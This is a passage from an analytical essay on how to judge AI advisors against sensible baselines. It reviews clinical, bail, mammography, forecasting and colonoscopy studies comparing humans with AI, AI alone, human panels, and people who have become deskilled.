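| Everett and colleagues | 75%, with references | 85% (AI first) or 82% (AI second) | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2%, without references | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The first two trials graded diagnostic reasoning on a points scale. The third counted how often the right diagnosis was among a doctor's top three.

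*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the adjusted gain in Goh and colleagues' trial as 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is still possible. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but this interval is also wide, from 2 to 30 points. The model answered each of the six cases only three times, using a prompt the researchers had refined, whereas the physicians wrote their own without training. The AI-alone score therefore partly reflects the researchers' skill with prompts, and the trial didn't test how much of the gap this explains.

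Everett and colleagues tried to close that gap by changing how doctors and the AI work together. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own, and the other answered first and then consulted the AI. In both groups, the AI could summarize where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's diagnoses first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors with references alone.

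That 75% comes from the initial answers of the group that consulted the AI second. Their 7-point gain is measured against those answers, so some of it may come from having a second look at the case. The 10-point gain comes from comparing different doctors, so it doesn't have this problem.

The AI's score is also less certain than the table suggests. The published paper gives 90% in the abstract but 87% in the results. It also reports a median of 89.5%, so 90% is probably the median and 87% the mean, which would be the better figure to compare with the doctors' scores. On either figure, the difference between the assisted doctors and the AI was not statistically significant. But the AI's score is based on only 30 answers, and the trial was designed to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could easily have missed a gap of 3 or 4 points.

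The researchers took those 30 answers from the group in which the AI went first. A score for the AI alone from the other group would have partly measured the doctors, because the AI there received the doctor's answers along with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

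In the kidney trial, the assisted doctors scored about 20 points above the unassisted ones and 20 points below GPT-5 alone. Without the score for GPT-5 alone, the trial would have looked like a clear success. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these. In the other 93, the doctor saw the right diagnosis and still didn't end up with a correct answer.

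The kidney trial's gain also depends on the comparator. Doctors in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time before they saw the suggestion, and improved by 32 points after seeing it. Compared with the control group, which scored 37.2%, their gain was only 20 points. Perhaps the AI group tried less hard at first because they knew help was coming, or were slightly weaker by chance. The 20-point gain might have been smaller if the control group had been given reference works. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) has a similar limitation, because every physician answered alone and then with the AI, and no group had guidelines or a search engine instead.

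Large gains are possible even when the control group has internet access. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomised 84 physicians to use the internet alone or the internet plus a model trained on rare diseases. Those with the model were 21 percentage points more accurate. In separate tests on records from four hospitals, the model's five suggestions included the right diagnosis for 48% of patients at one hospital and 84% at another. Because the model's accuracy varied this much between hospitals, the AI-alone score is a fair comparison only if the AI and the doctors are tested on the same cases.

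Most clinical evidence is more limited than this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. In the two that used combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, clinicians with AI scored 4.9 points higher than clinicians without it. But the researchers would expect the result in a new setting to fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also scored the AI alone, clinicians with AI didn't always beat it.

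### Scoring an AI that never made the decisions

In the trials above, graders could mark any answer, but in the Wisconsin bail hearings the outcome of release is unknown whenever the judge demands cash. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out how to compare the judge with the risk score alone, even though the judge decided every case.

They knew what the score recommended in every case. Where the judge made the same decision, the two are right or wrong together, so only the disagreements matter. In the hearings where the judge didn't see the score, there were two kinds:

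- In 20.7% of cases, the judge released the arrestee on a signature and the score recommended cash bail. Court records contain what these people did after release.
- In 9.4% of cases, the judge demanded cash and the score recommended release on a signature. Nobody knows what these people would have done.

Suppose that 20% of the first group misbehaved (an invented figure). The judge was then wrong in 4.1% of all cases, by releasing people who misbehaved. The score would have been wrong in 16.6%, by demanding cash from people who behaved well, so its error rate is 12.4 points higher before counting the second group. That gap shrinks by 9.4 points if everyone in the second group would have behaved well, and grows by 9.4 if everyone would have misbehaved. The score's error rate is therefore between 3.0 and 21.8 points higher than the judge's, so the judge does better throughout that range. If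 30% of the first group had misbehaved, the range would run from 1.1 points lower to 17.7 points higher, and we couldn't tell from the data which was better.

The full method narrows the range by also using the hearings where the judge saw the score. Those hearings were chosen at random, so outcomes from one group help fill gaps in the other.

The researchers applied this to 1,891 cases, looking at missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. For all three, the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. For violent crime, it would also have made significantly more errors overall.

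The two kinds of error may not be equally bad, so the researchers also varied how much worse or better needless cash bail is than a release that goes wrong. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judge if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. Below these values, we can't tell from the data which is better. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100, and the evidence never favoured the score.

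The method works for any algorithm that can produce a recommendation for each case, including one that didn't exist during the trial. The researchers had Llama 3, Meta's language model, decide the same cases from the same information the risk score uses. It was also harsher than the judge and made more errors. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the researchers tried only one older model with one prompt, which called for cash bail if the risks were "too high" but didn't define "too high". The data were also interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases. But anyone could repeat the test with a newer model on the same records, without letting it decide anyone's bail. *Triage Score* (2026) develops a related framework and applies it to the same risk score in a randomised trial in Utah.

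### Is the AI alone a real alternative?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that people who discuss the potential of combining humans and AI usually assume the combination will beat either one alone, because otherwise they would use the better of the two. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* similarly argues for testing medical AI alone, against humans alone, and against humans who use it. The kidney trial supports this view. A hospital that knew only about the 20-point gain might buy the tool without realizing that its doctors were still missing half of the corrections the AI had offered them.

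But the AI in these trials relied on someone having already examined the patients, ordered the tests and written up the relevant findings. For this reason, Bentegeac and colleagues say their result can't justify replacing doctors. If the clinics in the Kenyan trial did without their clinical officers, something else would have to question and examine the patients, and a study would have to test that whole system. The AI-alone score on written cases measures how well the AI does one step of the work.

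Average accuracy may also hide the doctor's main contribution. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping people involved can be worthwhile even if it lowers the average, when they prevent rare but very harmful errors. Researchers can test whether they do. In the kidney trial, only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, so doctors were rarely misled. Overall, though, they finished 20 points below the AI, so they lost more correct answers by not taking good advice than they saved by resisting bad advice. The answers they saved might have been the ones that mattered most to patients, but the trial's measure counted every case equally.

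### When a human has to decide

Some researchers leave out the AI-alone comparison because nobody could use the AI that way. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* compared doctors who edited AI drafts with doctors who wrote documents themselves, because unedited AI output is hard to use safely in routine care. Similarly, the law may require judges to make the final decision on bail. If automation is impossible, a hospital deciding whether to buy an advisor needs to know how much it would improve its doctors' performance. The AI doing better alone would not be a reason to refuse a tool that helps them.

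The AI's own score is still useful to that hospital. If doctors do no better with the AI than without it, and the AI alone is no better than they are, the hospital probably needs a different model. If the AI alone is much better, changing how its advice is presented or training the doctors may be enough. The ideal decision-maker from the rational-agent benchmark gives a more exact measure of how much the doctors could improve with the AI's advice, but the AI's score is much easier to get.

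The safety argument also depends on evidence that human review makes the output safe. Wang and colleagues found that documentation improved when clinicians used language models, but factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%. Requiring a human to approve each document doesn't ensure that the human finds the mistakes. To measure how many mistakes a reviewer removes, researchers have to score the drafts before and after review, and the score before review is the AI-alone result. Without that score, nobody can tell whether the requirement is working or when it has become unnecessary.

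Another objection is that accuracy leaves out other benefits, especially saving time. This is a fair criticism of studies that report only accuracy, but AI assistance doesn't always save time. Wang and colleagues found no overall time saving in the three studies that measured it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians made treatment decisions on five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) adds that the physicians with GPT-4 in that trial did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

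Where assistance does save time, the AI alone usually saves more. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took 18.5 minutes to rewrite a leaflet about jaw disorders themselves and 5.1 minutes to review an AI draft, a saving of 72%. The AI wrote the draft in less than 10 seconds. The clinicians' review adds about five minutes, but it is worth keeping because it raised the accuracy of the leaflets to the level of those the clinicians had written themselves.

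## Would a second doctor or a panel have helped as much?

Most trials of AI advisors compare one doctor who has the AI with one doctor who doesn't. But a hospital that wants fewer mistakes could also ask another doctor. An AI's diagnosis is partly a second opinion, and a second opinion often helps wherever it comes from. Without a group of doctors who consult a colleague, a trial can't show how much of the AI's benefit a colleague would have provided.

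### Why several opinions beat one

In the earlier hospital example, three doctors were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, and their majority vote was right 84.4% of the time. Any one doctor's two colleagues correct her mistake in 14.1% of cases (0.25 × 0.75²) and wrongly outvote her in 4.7% (0.75 × 0.25²), so following the majority improves her accuracy by 9.4 percentage points.

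The majority of five such doctors would be right 89.6% of the time, and the majority of seven 92.9%, so each additional pair helps less. Voting lowers accuracy if the doctors are usually wrong. If three doctors are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

Real doctors make many of the same mistakes, because they had similar training and the same symptoms mislead them. In the next example, each doctor is still right 75% of the time overall, but a fifth of the patients have a disease that looks like something else.

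| Patients (all figures invented) | Share | One doctor | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 80% | 90% | 97.2% |
| Misleading | 20% | 15% | 6.1% |
| All | 100% | 75% | 79.0% |

Measured against a panel's vote, the gain falls from 9.4 points to 4. Voting helps when a patient's symptoms are typical but hurts when they are misleading, because the one doctor who isn't misled is usually outvoted. Even a panel of a hundred would be right only about 80% of the time.

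Doctors can also influence each other. A radiologist who has read a colleague's report may agree with it because of that. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) models this by having some people copy a leader's answer with a given probability and otherwise judge for themselves. If two of our three doctors each copied the first doctor half the time, the majority would be right 77.3% of the time, and most of the benefit of asking the other two would be lost.

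### Votes, weights, ranked lists and arbitration

The main strength of a majority vote is that it needs no information about the voters, but this also means it counts less accurate voters as much as more accurate ones. If one doctor is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the hospital would do better to ask only the first doctor. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports that groups reading spine images generally did better than their average member, but beat their best member only when the members were similarly skilled.

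Weighting gives more say to people who have been right more often. It requires a record of their past answers, and if that record is short, the extra weight may go to people who were just lucky. Berger and colleagues point out that a plain majority vote is surprisingly hard to beat consistently, partly because it requires no estimation.

Votes don't work well for open questions, where every doctor may name a different disease. Each doctor can instead write a ranked list of possible diagnoses. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* tests three rules for combining such lists. One of them, a common rule, gives a diagnosis 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on, then adds up the points. Suppose one doctor ranks pneumonia first, another a blood clot in the lung, and a third inflamed rib cartilage. If the first and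 third doctors both rank the clot second, it gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 points. Pneumonia and inflamed cartilage get 1 point each if no other doctor lists them. A vote on first choices would have been a three-way tie.

Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that combining the lists of diagnoses from as few as two physicians was more accurate than using one physician's list, and that accuracy kept rising as groups grew to nine. Groups of non-specialists also outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. For a clinic with no cardiologist, a few generalists who each write down a list may therefore be a serious alternative to an AI.

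In arbitration, people discuss the cases where the first judgments differ or raise concern. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes how this works in Norwegian breast screening. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5. If either gives a 2 or higher, the case goes to a meeting to decide whether to call the woman back. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to a meeting, 3.2% led to a recall and 0.63% led to a cancer diagnosis. Sending a case to a meeting whenever either reader is suspicious produces many false alarms, and the meetings then rule out more than half of the cases.

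### Another doctor or a language model?

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison between an AI's opinion and a colleague's. The researchers used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases and then see the answer. Doctors had given 40,762 ranked lists of diagnoses for these cases. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B) and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

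People and models call the same disease by different names, so the researchers first matched every answer to a standard medical dictionary. They then gave each answer points by the ranked-list rule, multiplied each member's points by a weight, and added them up. Every weight began at 1. When a member got a practice case right, its weight rose by the share of the group that got the case wrong. In a group of five, the only member to find the answer gained 0.8, and nobody gained anything if all five found it. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had answered too few cases to be weighted individually. The researchers set the weights on a fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest.

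Adding a model to a group of doctors improved the group's accuracy, but a larger group should do better anyway. The researchers therefore also compared groups of the same size, one with n doctors and the other with n − 1 doctors and one model. On these cases, replacing a doctor with either of the two best models made the group more accurate, so adding one of those models helped more than adding another doctor. The same tended to be true of the third- and fourth-best models, depending on the group size and the measure of accuracy. The fifth model was worse than the average doctor.

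This is partly because most of the models were better than most of the doctors, and partly because the models and doctors made different mistakes. When a single physician's list missed the right diagnosis, which happened in 49% of cases, a model's list included it 31% to 51% of the time. When the combined list of five physicians missed it, which happened in 22% of cases, a model's list included it only 17% to 32% of the time. Together, these rates mean that a model listed a right diagnosis that a single doctor had missed in about 15% to 25% of all cases, but one that five doctors had all missed in only 4% to 7%.

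Adding one physician also improved every model's results. A single physician's list included the right answer in 30% to 38% of the cases a model had missed.

The study combined the answers by computer afterwards, and no doctor saw a model's answer. It therefore measures what an aggregator can do with an AI's opinion, which may be more than a doctor would do with it. In the kidney trial, for example, doctors who started out wrong and then saw the right suggestion failed to benefit from it about half the time. Unlike a doctor, an aggregator can't examine the patient, but it also can't ignore advice out of stubbornness. Zöller and colleagues also say that their gains are probably an upper bound, because the platform's editors may have favoured interesting cases over very common or very rare ones.

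### What happens when the models improve

The models in that study are from 2024 or earlier. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) suggests how much models have improved since then. On about 150 primary care cases, physicians scored 66.9 out of 100 for the tests they would order and 61.2 for the first treatment they would give. A version of Claude Opus scored 90.3 and 86.6. Graders rated 20.7% of the physicians' answers poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% of Opus's.

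A better model is a better substitute for the second doctor, but it also has less to gain from the first one. The arrangement that Berger and colleagues study, the hybrid confirmation tree, makes this easy to calculate. A doctor and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second doctor decides. If each doctor is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability m and all mistakes are independent, the final answer is right with probability

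h × m + h × (1 − m) × h + (1 − h) × m × h.

The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second doctor agrees with that one. If each doctor is right 75% of the time, this gives the following results.

| AI alone | Doctor, AI and tie-breaker | Three doctors | Doctors' opinions per case, with AI | Doctors' opinions per case, three doctors |
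|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.38 | 2.38 |
| 85% | 88.1% | 84.4% | 1.33 | 2.38 |
| 90% | 90.0% | 84.4% | 1.30 | 2.38 |
| 95% | 91.9% | 84.4% | 1.28 | 2.38 |

The panel of three needs 2.38 opinions on average, because the third doctor is needed only when the first two disagree. If an AI as accurate as a doctor replaces one of the three, the panel is just as accurate and needs one fewer doctor's opinion per case. An AI that is right more than 90% of the time is more accurate alone than on a panel with two of these doctors, because they would outvote it more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

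Berger and colleagues tested the arrangement on six sets of existing judgments, two on skin cancer, two on forecasts of world events, one on deepfakes and one on whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. In all six, it beat a vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but the AI alone did better still. People's mistakes overlapped with the AI's more than the formula assumes, which makes it harder for a combination to improve on the AI alone. A hospital that must have a human approve every decision could still prefer the combination to a panel.

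Whether people still add anything to the best AI depends on how different their mistakes are. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to detect AI-made images among 999 pieces of possible legal evidence. Any two models tended to get the same images right (correlations of 0.66 to 0.84), but people and any one model overlapped much less (0.26 to 0.34). A second AI model is therefore a poor replacement for a human reviewer, at least on this task. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about forecasts, where a weaker forecaster who makes different mistakes can add more than a stronger one who repeats the group's mistakes.

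Actual combinations of people and models have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and models did better than groups of only people or only models. But in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), where people and models predicted how new ventures would do, combining the best person with the best model did no better than that model alone, and adding weaker forecasters generally made the predictions worse. It's also hard for users to make a model disagree with people in a useful way. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* tried prompts meant to do this, and only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task stopped the model's errors from rising and falling with people's. So the doctors in Zöller and colleagues' study might add much less to today's models.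 The researchers could find out by running new models on the same cases, since they already have the doctors' answers.

### Breast screening already uses two readers

In most organised European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The natural baseline for an AI is therefore a pair of radiologists, which is harder to beat than the single readers in most laboratory studies.

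The Swedish MASAI trial used this comparator. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

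| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were the trial's main measure because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just within the trial's non-inferiority margin of 20%. AusDoc's headline presented the 12% cut as a fact, but the trial did not establish that AI reduced the rate.

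The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant and, judging by the published rates, came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. With AI, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found after screening. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening anyway, and a few might never have caused harm. The AI clearly helped radiologists find more cancers, but we don't yet know how much the women benefited.

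The saving in work is easier to interpret. Nordic Life Science's *AI* reports that radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. For most women, then, an AI and one radiologist did at least as well as two radiologists. The trial can't show whether radiologists found the extra cancers mainly because the AI marked the images or because they knew which women were at high risk.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, treated the AI as an independent reader. Two radiologists and an AI examined the mammograms of over 55,500 women at a Stockholm hospital, so the researchers could count how many cancers each combination of readers would have found in the same women. Medical Xpress (2023) gives the results.

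| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

An AI as the second reader found 11 more cancers than a second radiologist did. A hospital that kept both radiologists and added the AI would find 19 more than it does now, but would save no reading time.

It also matters which radiologist the AI replaces. In the Danish data behind *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first readers. The researchers simulated replacing each group, and expected to find fewer cancers when the AI replaced the second readers. In both simulations, the radiologists had about half as many mammograms to read.

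MASAI's comparison doesn't fit the decision in countries such as the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. A 44% cut from two readings per woman leaves slightly more than one, so adopting the Swedish system there would slightly increase the reading workload. The gain in detection would probably be larger than in Sweden, because one reader misses more cancers than two readers do. But an American hospital that tested AI against its own practice would also be giving some women a second reader for the first time. To find out how much of the gain came from the second reader, it would need another group with second readings and no AI.

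### Rib fractures

*AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection on CT images* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger advantage over double reading. The study used CT scans from 243 injured patients. A junior radiologist and then a senior one had read each scan in 2019 or 2020 as part of their normal work. In 2024, the original junior readers read the same scans again with AI. They identified 94.2% of the patients with fractures, compared with 69.2% for the original double readings, and raised no false alarms among the 55 patients without fractures. The AI alone identified 95.7% of the patients with fractures.

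It would be surprising if an AI improved on two radiologists by 25 points here when the gain in MASAI, a far larger and randomised trial, was under 7. One likely reason for the larger gain is that the junior readers had become more experienced. Some were in their second or third year of training when they first read the scans, and had four or five more years of experience by the time they used the AI. Another is that the original readers were writing reports for doctors treating injuries, and most of the fractures in the study were old ones, which they may have seen but left out. A group that read the scans again without AI would have dealt with both problems, but the study didn't have one.

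Still, some of the difference is probably real. Among fresh fractures in which the bone had barely moved, the AI found 85.3% and the original pair found 46.9%, a gap that old fractures can't explain. A second human reader may not help much with a fracture that is hard for any human to see, because both readers are likely to miss it.

### Professional forecasters against bots

Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, runs tournaments that compare a panel of ten professional forecasters with a panel of ten AI bots on the same questions. Each panel's answer to a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' probabilities. In spring 2026, Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the panel through luck on the shared questions.

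*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the latest round by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

The result depends on whom we compare. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, and nine had done so in the spring. But that ranking adds up points over all questions, so it penalises bots that skip some. In the spring, one bot had a higher average score than six of the professionals but finished 15th because it had answered only 71 of the 99 questions. A team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals in the summer, while a team of all 274 bots lost to them by 12.08 points.

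There are also better ways to combine human forecasts than taking the median of a single round of answers. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared the average forecast of a group of language models with a prediction market, where people trade on the outcome and respond to one another's bets. The models' Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was about twice the market's, meaning their forecasts were considerably worse. An earlier study had found a group of models as good as a human crowd, but that crowd was made up of non-expert volunteers who answered only once. The two results can both be right because the studies used different kinds of human crowd.

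These contests show what an organisation could get from a panel of bots or a panel of professionals, and bots are presumably much cheaper to consult than ten professionals. But none of the contests tests a forecaster who uses a bot, so they don't measure a bot's value as an advisor.

### Matching the cost and the time

A large enough panel of good doctors will beat almost any single doctor with an AI, but that is little help to a hospital that can't afford the panel. A fairer test gives both options the same budget. In this example, a doctor's opinion costs £20, and using the AI costs £4 per case: £2 for the software and £2 for the doctor's extra time.

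| Option (all figures invented) | Extra cost per case | Right |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | £0 | 75% |
| One doctor with AI | £4 | 82% |
| Vote of three, with the third asked only if needed | £27.50 | 84.4% |
| The same vote, on a random 14.5% of cases | £4 | 76.4% |

The vote is more accurate than the assisted doctor but costs almost seven times as much. For the price of the AI, the hospital could hold a vote on about one case in seven, which would add only 1.4 points if the cases were chosen at random. In practice, doctors would ask about the cases they were unsure of, which would help a lot if they knew when they were likely to be wrong. But even if they asked only about cases they had got wrong, spending £4 per case would bring their accuracy to 81.4%, so in this example the assisted doctor is more accurate at equal cost. A cheaper second opinion or a weaker AI might change that result.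 A trial could test this by letting doctors in the control group refer a fixed share of their cases to a colleague.

The comparison also needs to account for time. In the trial where physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher, they also spent about two minutes longer on each case. A control group that spent two more minutes rereading the case or phoning a colleague might have closed some of the gap.

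The budget should include the work that follows the first judgment. Hovda and colleagues calculated how much time Norway would save by replacing one of its two mammogram readers with AI. Reading takes 6.5 working years annually, or 9% of radiologists' work at the country's breast centres, so halving it would save about 3.3 working years. They allowed one minute for each reading and an hour of a radiologist's time for each woman called back, so one extra recall uses up the saving from 60 mammograms. If the AI raised the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9%, it would save no time at all, even before paying for the software. MASAI offers some reassurance, since specificity was the same in both groups. Hovda and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the main benefit of AI in screening will be finding more cancers, because there is so little reading time to save.

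## What happens when the baseline itself changes?

Doctors who have worked with an AI for a year may not perform as they did before they had it. Some will have learned from it, and others may have stopped looking as carefully. "Without AI" can therefore mean people who never had the AI, people who had it and lost it, or people who still use last year's version.

Suppose a clinic's doctors found growths in 28% of patients before they had an AI. After a year of using it, they find growths in 26% of patients with the current version, 25% with last year's version, and 22% with the AI switched off.

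| Comparator (all figures invented) | Growths found | Doctors with the current AI (26%) minus comparator | Decision that the difference informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors before they had AI | 28% | −2 points | Whether another clinic should introduce it |
| Doctors who have lost it | 22% | +4 points | Whether this clinic should leave it on tomorrow |
| Doctors with last year's version | 25% | +1 point | Whether to pay for the upgrade |

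Detection with the AI is 4 points higher than the doctors' current unaided detection but 2 points lower than their earlier unaided detection, which has since fallen by 6 points. A trial that switched the AI on and off at random in this clinic would show the 4-point gain, and the clinic would be right to leave the AI on tomorrow. But another clinic that bought the AI because of that trial could eventually find fewer growths than it did before.

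The 28% is also a year old, and other things besides the doctors may have changed since then. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) argues that the proper comparison is with how people would have developed without the AI, since practice and forgetting change them anyway. Suppose detection at a similar clinic that never had the AI fell from 28% to 25% over the same year because its patients were younger. Compared with that clinic, the AI raises detection by 1 point instead of lowering it by 2, and only 3 of the 6 lost points come from a change in the doctors.

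### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The AI then switched on and off automatically on different days as part of a randomised trial. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the centres' records to compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

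| Examinations | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The AI appears to raise detection by 2.9 points if we compare the last two rows and to lower it by 3.1 if we compare the last row with the first, though either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in the same way, because doctors in the control groups had got used to AI. This could apply only to trials in which the same doctors worked both with and without AI, and used it for long enough to change their habits.

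The study was observational. Days were randomised to AI or no AI only after the introduction, so randomisation did not make the patients before and after comparable. The later patients were younger (median age 59, compared with 62) and more of them were men. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have been at lower risk. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjustment for age and sex, but the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from older ones.

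The records also lacked withdrawal times. In the Wuhan trial, a gauge that discouraged doctors from withdrawing the colonoscope too quickly raised detection by almost 10 points, so slightly faster withdrawal could explain the whole Polish decline. If the AI had led doctors to withdraw faster, that would still be a drawback of using it, but a change of habit is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

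*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays another objection, that the number of adenomas per patient and the detection of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per patient fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, which is almost the same relative drop as in the main result. Detection of advanced adenomas didn't decline at all, but there were only about 90 of them in the comparison, too few to rule out a large change in either direction.

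Two other studies found no loss. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI.

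*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
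|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after they had used the AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31% is unlikely for them, but a smaller one is possible. They also had no measurable benefit from the AI while they were using it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

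The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret. Their last phase came, on average, about two years after their first colonoscopy in the study, and we would expect trainees to improve in that time anyway. Their detection rate was 4.4 points higher in that phase than at the start, but mostly because the doctors with higher rates did more of the examinations. When the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, they found no clear change. The AI may have slowed their learning, or trainees at this stage may improve little. The study had no trainees who never used AI, so we can't tell which. Okumura and colleagues' study also lacked such a group.

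I would put the Polish result down as a warning that nobody has yet confirmed.

### Taking the AI away in an experiment

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by assigning people to use AI or not, then testing everyone without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with high-school students practising mathematics. Some used an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-4, some used a version that acted as a tutor, and a control group had no AI. Both versions improved students' practice work. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot did worse than the control group, while the tutor version largely avoided this harm.

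Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the evidence of harm is fragile. Students in the same class resemble each other, so researchers need many classes to be confident of an effect. The drop in exam results became doubtful under a stricter correction for the small number of groups. The evidence for a gap between practice and exam results is stronger, since even the tutor's large benefit during practice produced no detectable gain on the exam.

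In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested adults recruited online. In the first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group.

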